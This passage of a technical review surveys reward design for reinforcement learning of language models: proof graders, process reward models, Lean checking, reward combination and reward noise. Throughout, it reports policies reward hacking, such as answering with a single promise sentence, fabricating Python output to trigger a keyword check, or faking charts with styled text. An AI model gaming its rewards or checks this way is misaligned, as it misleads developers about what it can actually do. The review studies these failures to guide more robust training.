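As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The grader analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets 1. The researchers send the remaining proofs to a person or discard them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' labels but give no figure.

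The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the trained grader, scored these proofs. The results depend on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experiments show that revision helps, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier or the self-assessment reward contributed.

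### How often graders miss invalid proofs

Later work has tried to make graders cheaper to train and to measure their errors. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reduces the need for expert labels by using a large, human-audited corpus of proofs from varied sources and models. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, all fully annotated by experts.

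| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the trusted judge in several experiments described earlier, accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs. These proofs are harder to grade than most because the researchers favored ones that a smaller model had graded inconsistently across repeated readings. Even so, the last column supports DeepSeek's concern about invented flaws, since GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections.

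Being good at writing proofs did not guarantee being good at grading them. On a matched set of doctoral problems, models that were better at writing proofs rejected more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). In the full test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as an error.

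Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on about 2,000 expert annotations to grade proofs for their benchmark. As at DeepSeek, a meta-verifier supplied part of the training signal, but its task is easier than that of DeepSeek's because it compares the grader's analysis with an expert's analysis of the same proof. The meta-verifier's scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but it can't be used on a proof that no expert has annotated.

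On 94 held-out proofs, a grader rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones. Rewarding its analysis as well raised this to 72.1%, and the grader accepted about the same share of valid proofs. Training on more annotations, mostly of flawed proofs, made the grader too strict, so it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. After about 1,200 repaired proofs were added to the training data, it accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

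### Requiring every reading to accept

The last component is a rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). The grader reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the grader accepts it every time. With this rule, the grader accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. The harmonic mean of these two rates is 82.1. The paper calls this measure the Rough F1 score because it ignores the quality of the explanations. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs.

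Unanimity should reduce false positives and increase false negatives. If each reading accepts a valid proof with probability a and an invalid one with probability b, and the readings are independent, k readings all accept with probabilities a^k and b^k. Here is the calculation with the grader's own single-reading rates:

| Readings that must all accept | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
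|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 81.4% | 23.0% |
| 2, if independent | 66.3% | 5.3% |
| 4, if independent | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| 8, if independent | 19.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 8 (measured) | 79.4% | 15.0% |

If the eight readings were independent, they would have rejected almost every invalid proof and four fifths of the valid ones. The measured change is much smaller for both. Kong and colleagues describe the readings as independent, and the grader samples each one separately, but all eight come from the same model reading the same proof. The measured rates for invalid proofs could arise if the grader accepted about 15% of them on every reading and the others only about 9% of the time. Repeated reading would then remove the grader's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones.

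This correlation also keeps the rule from rejecting most correct work. DeepSeek's 64 checks are even more demanding. If the checks were independent and each wrongly rejected 1% of valid proofs, only 53% of valid proofs would pass all 64.

Using different models as readers helps less than one might expect, because their errors also overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Kong and colleagues used their grader to score a benchmark, not to train a prover, so the score of 82.1 doesn't show how reliable it would be as a reward. Training a policy against it would reward flawed proofs that pass every reading.

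### Scoring each step

With one grade for the whole proof, training still reinforces or discourages every token equally. A process reward model scores each step, so training can reinforce a good opening and discourage the step where the solution went wrong.

Training a model to grade reasoning steps requires labels for those steps. People can mark each step as correct or incorrect, but this is slow and imperfect. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection, are wrong. A cheaper method estimates each label by sampling. A model continues the solution several times after a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight succeeds after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake.

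These estimates measure the chance of success, not whether the step is valid. A valid step that leads to a dead end gets a low score, and a false step that the model usually corrects later gets a high one. The method also needs a final answer to check, so it does not work for proofs.

A developer who wants one reward per solution then has to combine the step scores, and the method affects what the policy learns. Multiplying the scores favors short solutions, since three steps at 0.9 give 0.73 and ten give 0.35. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) chose a method to suit each process reward model they tested. They used the last step's score for Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen's, which looks for the first error.

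They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME problems, using only these rewards. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
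| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest did not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the policy still got almost every answer wrong. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing hardly changed the scores of Skywork's larger model. The sensitivity to wording therefore probably appeared because training had selected for phrases that the reward model scored highly.

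With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only a sentence promising to solve it step by step. That sentence contained no mathematical error, so its lowest step score was perfect. The reward model had resisted the researchers' attempts to find token sequences that inflated its scores, but the policy still exploited it in training.

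The experiment was severe because the policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of earning more reward by solving them.

### Step scores only when every rollout fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, propose a more limited use for process reward models. When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, training uses only the rule-based checker. It uses step scores only when the checker rejects every rollout and GRPO would otherwise have no learning signal. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct rollout for 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection.

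In such a group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same rollout. The advantage of step j in rollout i is

A_ij = (c_ij − mean(c)) / std(c), where c_ij = r_ij + r_i,j+1 + … + r_i,S

Here r is a step score, S is the number of steps in the rollout, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step in the group. The sum credits a step for what it leads to. Adding a constant to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so the policy can't gain from a behavior that raises every sum equally.

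But the sums also depend on position. Suppose every rollout has three steps and every step scores 0.5. The sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update reinforces the first step and discourages the last, though the reward model gave both the same score. If scores are positive, adding steps also raises the sums of earlier steps, so VeriGate's protection against uniform changes doesn't cover padding.

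Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several combinations. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker only | 24.8% | 71.1% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 31.2% |
| Product of step scores, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7% | 71.0% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every prompt | 21.7% | 67.7% |
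| VeriGate | 27.8% | 72.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the step scores apply. With that restriction, even the crude product does nearly as well as VeriGate. The paper's reported improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 with the small model and 1.6 with a 7-billion-parameter one. More than two thirds of the small model's gain came from a single benchmark, AMC. VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which needs no process reward model, by only 1.2 points. In a separate test on the hardest prompts, accuracy stayed below 2%, so the step scores rarely helped the policy find a solution.

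VeriGate needs a reliable checker to decide when to use the step scores. A developer training a policy on prose proofs doesn't have one.

### Translating a proof into a formal language

For some mathematics, Lean's automatic check can now replace the learned grader. Until recently, translating a proof into a formal language took too much work for most purposes. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years, and calls automatic translation practical as of 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that its agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

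Lean can also provide rewards for individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) divides a proof into its individual commands and bases step-level rewards on where Lean reports an error, so it doesn't need a process reward model. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies formal checking to logic problems in ordinary language. After reasoning freely, the policy writes steps that a program can verify. Each step states a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the rule of logic that connects them.

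A formal check verifies a proof, but not that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false, and no policy could earn a reward for proving it. The opposite mistake is a statement with contradictory assumptions, which is trivial to prove, so a policy could earn a reward without proving the intended result.

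If the policy writes the statement as well as the proof, it can earn reward by making the statement easy to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this problem for software, where models can pass the checker with specifications too weak to capture what the program should do. A developer can avoid the problem by setting the statement beforehand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed that the project's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

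Newer mathematics may have no trusted statement to match. Xena notes that the formalized statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions that nobody is known to have checked in full. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but a reward based only on whether the code compiles would have accepted all of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them. About 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with at least 99% for rule-based checkers on ordinary mathematics questions.

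Even when the theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish proving a theorem formally from translating a particular written argument. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. A translator that can prove theorems may replace a faulty step with a valid one. Lean would then accept the proof, and a policy rewarded for its written argument would get full marks despite the error.

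## Combining programmatic and learned rewards in one training run

No single reward covers everything a general assistant has to do, such as solving equations, writing code and giving advice, so developers combine rewards. They can route each prompt to the scorer that suits it, add scores together, let one score cancel another, or train with different rewards in successive stages. Most published systems use more than one of these methods.

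### Routing each prompt to one reward

Developers label each prompt with its task type, and a program calls the matching scorer. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model from China, describes a training stage that mixes mathematics, science, code and problems solved with tools. Each domain and data source has its own judge model or test system, and all of them return a yes-or-no reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which covers training for agents, also reduces every reward to 0 or 1. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the response instead, so a correct response can still earn its reward.

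A shared scale matters because a preference reward model's scores can range far beyond 0 and 1. If PPO receives a reward of 0 or 1 on mathematics and a score that varies by 20 points on requests for advice, the advice scores dominate the updates. For this reason, Yin, Fu and colleagues divided their reward model's scores by 20 in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026).

GRPO removes the difference in scale when it divides by each group's standard deviation, but the two kinds of prompt still have unequal influence. The responses in a mathematics group often all get the same reward, so the group provides no signal, whereas a reward model almost never gives tied scores. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are chat, and 60% of the mathematics groups are tied. Chat prompts then supply about 71% of the groups that change the policy.

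Some tasks are only partly checkable. For these, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) assigns a scoring method to each rubric criterion rather than one to the whole prompt, so checkable and partly checkable prompts can share one GRPO run.

### Adding rewards together

When several rewards apply to the same response, the usual method is a weighted sum:

r = w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2 + … + w_K · r_K

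*DeepSeek-R1* trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone. It summed two rewards with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

An easy format bonus can outweigh correctness. Take four rollouts, of which one is correct but lacks the tags, two are wrong but have them, and one is wrong and lacks them. These are the advantages under GRPO:

| Reward | Correct, no tags | Wrong, tags | Wrong, tags | Wrong, no tags |
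|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correctness + format | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Correctness + 0.1 × format | +1.72 | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| Each normalized separately, then added | +0.73 | +0.42 | +0.42 | −1.58 |
| Correctness, but only with tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the update reinforces the wrong answers with tags as strongly as the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this reward collapse, because different combinations of rewards produce the same advantage.

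Reducing the format weight to 0.1 fixes this group but not all groups. If all four answers are wrong and two have the tags, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with a weight of 1. On hard questions, where whole groups often fail, the policy would mainly learn format. The damage is usually temporary, because a policy soon learns to use the tags every time, after which the bonus no longer affects the advantages. This may be why equal weights did no obvious harm to R1-Zero.

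A learned score doesn't level off in the same way. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the reward that varies most can dominate the sum, whatever weights the developer intended. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, and a preference score has a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 0.2. The preference score then contributes 2.5 times as much variation as correctness (a weighted standard deviation of 1.0 against 0.4).

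*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results:

A_i = w_1 · A_1,i + w_2 · A_2,i + … + w_K · A_K,i

A_k,i is the advantage rollout i would have if reward k were the only one. The table omits a final step that rescales the sums across the whole batch. In the example, separate normalization puts the correct answer ahead again, even with equal weights. It also keeps the effect of a small weight small, so when every answer is wrong, a format weight of 0.1 gives advantages of only ±0.1 before the final step. In GDPO's experiments on tool use, the format and correctness rewards both ended higher with GDPO than with GRPO. On mathematics, training with GRPO collapsed, while the correctness reward kept rising with GDPO.

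Normalizing each reward separately enlarges tiny, possibly meaningless differences in a learned model's preference scores. If the raw rewards were simply added, those differences would hardly matter next to the reward for a correct answer.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an environment will return to an agent. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the developers multiply the average by 5. For part of the data, a program also gives a score of 0 or 25, and the developers combine the judge's and the program's scores in a ratio of 9 to 1. They describe the program as an objective anchor that reduces reward hacking. But if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, passing the program's check adds only 2.5 points to the reward. A model could make up for failing the check by gaining one level on three of the judge's five qualities, which adds 2.7 points.

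Policies can also exploit the programmatic reward. *CogEvol* (2026), on generating teaching materials, scores slides with 0.6 times a vision-language judge's rating plus 0.4 times a rule-based score for layout. The rules went through five versions, each correcting something the policy had just learned to exploit. In one case, the policy avoided the rules for charts by imitating charts with styled text. The developers re-scored every baseline whenever they changed the reward, since scores from different versions aren't comparable.

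The reward weights can also change during training. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) trains a judge of scientific images with one reward for a correct verdict and another for reasoning that covers the points in a rubric. It adjusts the weights as accuracy improves so that the reward for rubric coverage does not outweigh the reward for a correct verdict.

### Letting one reward cancel another

A gate sets the reward to zero unless the response meets some condition. It suits faults that a response's strengths should not offset. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a gate that gives no reward to open-ended responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language.

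The last row of the table shows the drawback. If only responses with tags can earn credit for correctness, the one correct answer gets nothing and the group provides no signal. If the format bonus instead counted only for correct answers, the advantages would be the same as with correctness alone. The policy would learn the format only from groups in which some correct answers have the tags and others don't.

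Gating also makes errors in the gating signal more harmful. If a judge wrongly decides that a claim is overconfident, a good answer loses its whole reward instead of a fraction. And when a correctness check gates a preference score, the preference model alone determines the advantages in every group where all the answers are correct, so the policy learns style on easy questions.

### DeepSeek-R1's late preference stage

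DeepSeek combined routing with stages. It kept learned rewards out of most of the training to avoid reward hacking and save the resources needed for retraining. This was possible partly because it chose questions that its checkers could grade. The supplement lists 26,000 mathematics questions with short answers, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

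R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of readable examples. The first reinforcement-learning stage added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the target language, to the rule-based rewards. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

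DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks for another round of fine-tuning. This time it did use a learned verifier. DeepSeek-V3 compared responses with the reference answer where rules couldn't check them. The policy is less likely to exploit a filter like this than a reward, because it doesn't adapt to the filter's outputs over thousands of updates.

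The final reinforcement-learning stage brought in two reward models for general requests, while reasoning questions kept their rule-based rewards. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, with several precautions:

- DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order.
- DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.
- Chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall.
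- The model scored only the final summary, to limit its influence on the reasoning.

The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts whose responses carried a label of safe or unsafe. It read the whole output, reasoning included.

DeepSeek applied preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The supplement plots a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. This is only one run, but programs can check Codeforces solutions, so a judge's preferences can't explain the decline.

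The table shows how results changed from stage to stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (rule-based rewards only) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after rule-based and language rewards | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
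| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after the final stage | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The final stage greatly raised the two win rates without lowering the reasoning scores. The preference rewards' share of this gain is unclear because rule-based training continued through the same stage. The win rates also somewhat overstate the reward model's quality. DeepSeek-V3 labeled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format for judges, so the policy trained on something close to the benchmark's grading. R1 never regained R1-Zero's score on GPQA-Diamond, and most of that loss occurred in the first round of fine-tuning.

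### Skills lost between stages

Training a policy for one goal after another can erode what it learned earlier. *GLM-5* describes this problem in training that moves from reasoning to agent tasks to general requests. The general stage combines rules, scalar reward models and generative judges. According to the report, scalar models give steadier scores but are easier to exploit, while generative judges are noisier but harder to exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies fooled reasoning judges with invented rules, which suggests that generative judges can still be exploited.

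To recover lost skills, the developers of GLM-5 added a last stage with no reward model or checker. The final checkpoint of each earlier stage serves as a teacher for prompts from its own training set. The policy writes a response, and each token's advantage is

A_t = log(π_teacher(token) / π(token))

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. With the probabilities reversed, it is −0.69. Training on this advantage pulls the policy back towards each teacher on the tasks that teacher was trained for, and also towards any bad behavior the teacher learned from its reward.

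StepFun instead used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each domain, then fine-tuned a single model on the experts' filtered responses and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Because the experts are separate, training one can't overwrite what another has learned, but StepFun has to train several models to produce the final one.

### Step 3.5 Flash's reward system

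For checkable tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* uses rules to check logic, instruction following and code, and a model to check science and mathematics. Learned verifiers beat Math-Verify by 2.0% on average in a comparison over 450 training steps on an internal model, similar to the gain Ma and colleagues found with general-verifier.

The final system's verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, has instructions to compare the final answer with the reference, then check every step of the solution and reject any response with a reasoning error, even if the answer is right. If the comparison used the same instructions, the 2.0% combines the benefit of recovering false negatives with the effect of this stricter standard.

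For open-ended tasks, a generative reward model reasons about the policy's response and a fixed reference response, then outputs its confidence that the policy's response is better. StepFun converts this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win probability, which becomes the reward. A penalty on the confidence score discourages long responses. The win probability lies between 0 and 1, like a checker's output, so neither kind of prompt dominates training just because its rewards are larger. But as with RRC's anchors, the comparison stops being useful once the policy nearly always beats the reference.

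The generative reward model can prefer the right response for a bad reason. StepFun therefore added MetaRM, another verifier that lowers the reward model's own training reward when it reaches the correct preference through flawed logic. MetaRM resembles the meta-verifier in DeepSeek's proof grader. Over 200 training steps, the version with MetaRM did 0.5 to 3% better on every benchmark.

StepFun also scores research reports with rubrics. The judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but StepFun converts these marks to binary rewards because "partially satisfied" marks often did not match experts' preferences. Partial credit was also the most common judging error in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

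### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

These systems are based on the assumption that reasoning needs a correctness reward and conversation needs a preference reward. Yin and colleagues tested that assumption by varying the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, keeping the algorithm and settings almost identical. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a correctness check or Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar preference model that was not given a reference answer. In the table, HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and the last two columns are win rates.

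| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule-based checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | general-verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
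| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with the reward model nearly matched RLVR on mathematics and code, though it trailed on AIME and MBPP. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Training with a correctness check raised open-ended scores well above the base model's, but they stayed low whichever prompts the policy trained on. Only training with the reward model raised them further, and the scores increased as the training prompts became more open-ended. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model, and a second judge also ranked chat training first, though by a smaller margin.

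The result on mathematics is weaker evidence for preference rewards than it looks. All five runs in the table gained 6 to 8 points on MATH-500, which suggests that much of the gain comes from something a base model can learn from any of these rewards. It may be learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, the base model ran to the length limit in 25.6% of its responses, and the trained policies did so in at most a few percent. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning because formatting errors were rare before and after training. But their error analysis counted endless repetition as a reasoning error, so learning to stop would also look like better reasoning. A run with random rewards, which improved an earlier Qwen model, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

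Results from models that already follow instructions support this reading. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat training raised the MATH-500 score only from 43.6% to 47.2%, and RLVR raised it to 46.8%. Aggarwal and colleagues, who also started from a post-trained model, saw almost no gain on mathematics from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

The runs also lasted only 60 iterations, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens. Huang and colleagues' policy took about 450 iterations to exploit its verifier, and DeepSeek's concern was about large-scale training. The study therefore can't show that a preference reward is safe for reasoning over a long run.

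Yin and colleagues also compared ways of combining the two rewards on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts. Scoring mathematics with the checker and chat with the reward model gave 81.0% on MATH-500 and 46.5% on AlpacaEval. Using the reward model for everything gave 78.6% and 54.0% in one run and 80.6% and 52.5% in another, so the checker's apparent advantage on mathematics is within the noise. The combined setup's loss on AlpacaEval is larger than the difference between those two runs, but it may come from dividing the chat scores by 20, which made them count for less.

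Training first on mathematics with the checker and then on chat with the reward model gave the best MATH-500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run (83.2%) and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. The opposite order gave 80.4% on MATH-500 and 80.2% on Arena-Hard, and the mathematics stage lowered the policy's AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. DeepSeek also introduced its preference rewards last. However, each two-stage run had twice as much training as the single-stage runs, so its lead over them may come more from the extra steps than from the order.

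## How errors in the reward change what the policy learns

Rewards include some wrong scores no matter how developers combine them. Some errors only slow learning, while others leave the policy worse than it was before training. Random errors are the easiest to analyze.

### The signal left after random errors

Consider a checker that gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 and makes mistakes at fixed rates. On average, correct responses earn 1 minus the false-negative rate, and wrong responses earn the false-positive rate. The difference is

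J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a checker accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1. If a checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, J is 0 and the reward contains no information about correctness. If J is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average than correct ones.

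Gupta and Joshi report the error rates of two checkers on MATH-500, taken from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. The language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. Correct answers therefore received about 0.9 more reward on average than wrong ones with the rule-based checker, but only about 0.5 more with the language-model checker.

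If the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward, J is also the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong responses. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the difference becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share c of the rollouts is correct, the average reward is m = false-positive rate + J × c, and σ = √(m(1 − m)). Here is the calculation for the two checkers, assuming large groups:

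| Checker | J | 5% of rollouts correct | 50% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 4.59 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rule-based | 0.896 | 4.33 | 1.80 | 2.52 |
| Language model | 0.502 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.29 |

False positives do the most damage on hard questions. When 5% of rollouts are correct, the language model grader rewards nearly eight wrong responses for every correct one, and most of the variation in reward is unrelated to correctness. False negatives matter more on easy questions, where the rule-based checker loses almost half the signal.

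Rad and colleagues also derive how the share of wrong responses to a prompt, w, changes during training with learning rate η:

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

If J is positive, w falls towards zero, and if J is negative, w rises towards one. If J is zero, w does not change systematically. The size of J affects only how fast w moves, so a checker that makes many random errors should eventually produce as good a policy as a perfect checker would, provided J is still positive.

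w can take a long time to shrink. With no false negatives, it eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so t must grow by a factor of about 3.2 to reduce w tenfold. With any false negatives, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the same reduction requires t to grow tenfold.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with random errors in the reward. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, though the runs lasted only two passes through the data. Errors lowered the final accuracy even when J was positive. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 20.8% without errors. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

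### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A checker that rejects "1/2" when a period follows it breaks this assumption because its error depends on punctuation, and the policy can learn to leave out the period. The error rates must also stay the same as the policy changes, and the policy must sometimes answer correctly so that there are correct answers to reinforce.

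Using one J for many questions also assumes that the rates are similar across them, which is doubtful. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

The prediction that policies eventually recover also requires training without a KL penalty. With the penalty, random errors lower the accuracy of the optimal policy, and longer training can't make up the difference. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct response by exp(1/β) when the checker is perfect, but only by exp(J/β) when it makes random errors. If the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, β = 0.1 and rewards are not normalized, the optimal policy answers it correctly 99.6% of the time with a perfect checker, 98.7% with the rule-based checker and about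 60% with the language model.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on a property of the response, such as a word or a format. The policy can change how often its responses have that property, so the error rate changes during training. In the earlier experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies learned to avoid false negatives by dropping a LaTeX marker or answering in Chinese. The study also tested false positives, using the same sums of decimal numbers. The table shows accuracy on new questions after up to 500 training steps.

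| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

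Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points when the reward accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but the model became almost unable to add when the reward accepted every response containing the word "python".

With "python", both policies learned to write Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output, although they could have just inserted the word into an otherwise correct solution. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start and did most of the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every rollout contained the word, all the rewards in a group were equal and the policy stopped learning. Accuracy therefore leveled off with "Certainly" but collapsed with "python".

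To predict which outcome a fault will cause, the researchers define a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage using the accurate checker, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means that these responses tend to be worse than others for the same question. They trained a separate policy for each of about 60 three-token phrases, including these four:

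| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
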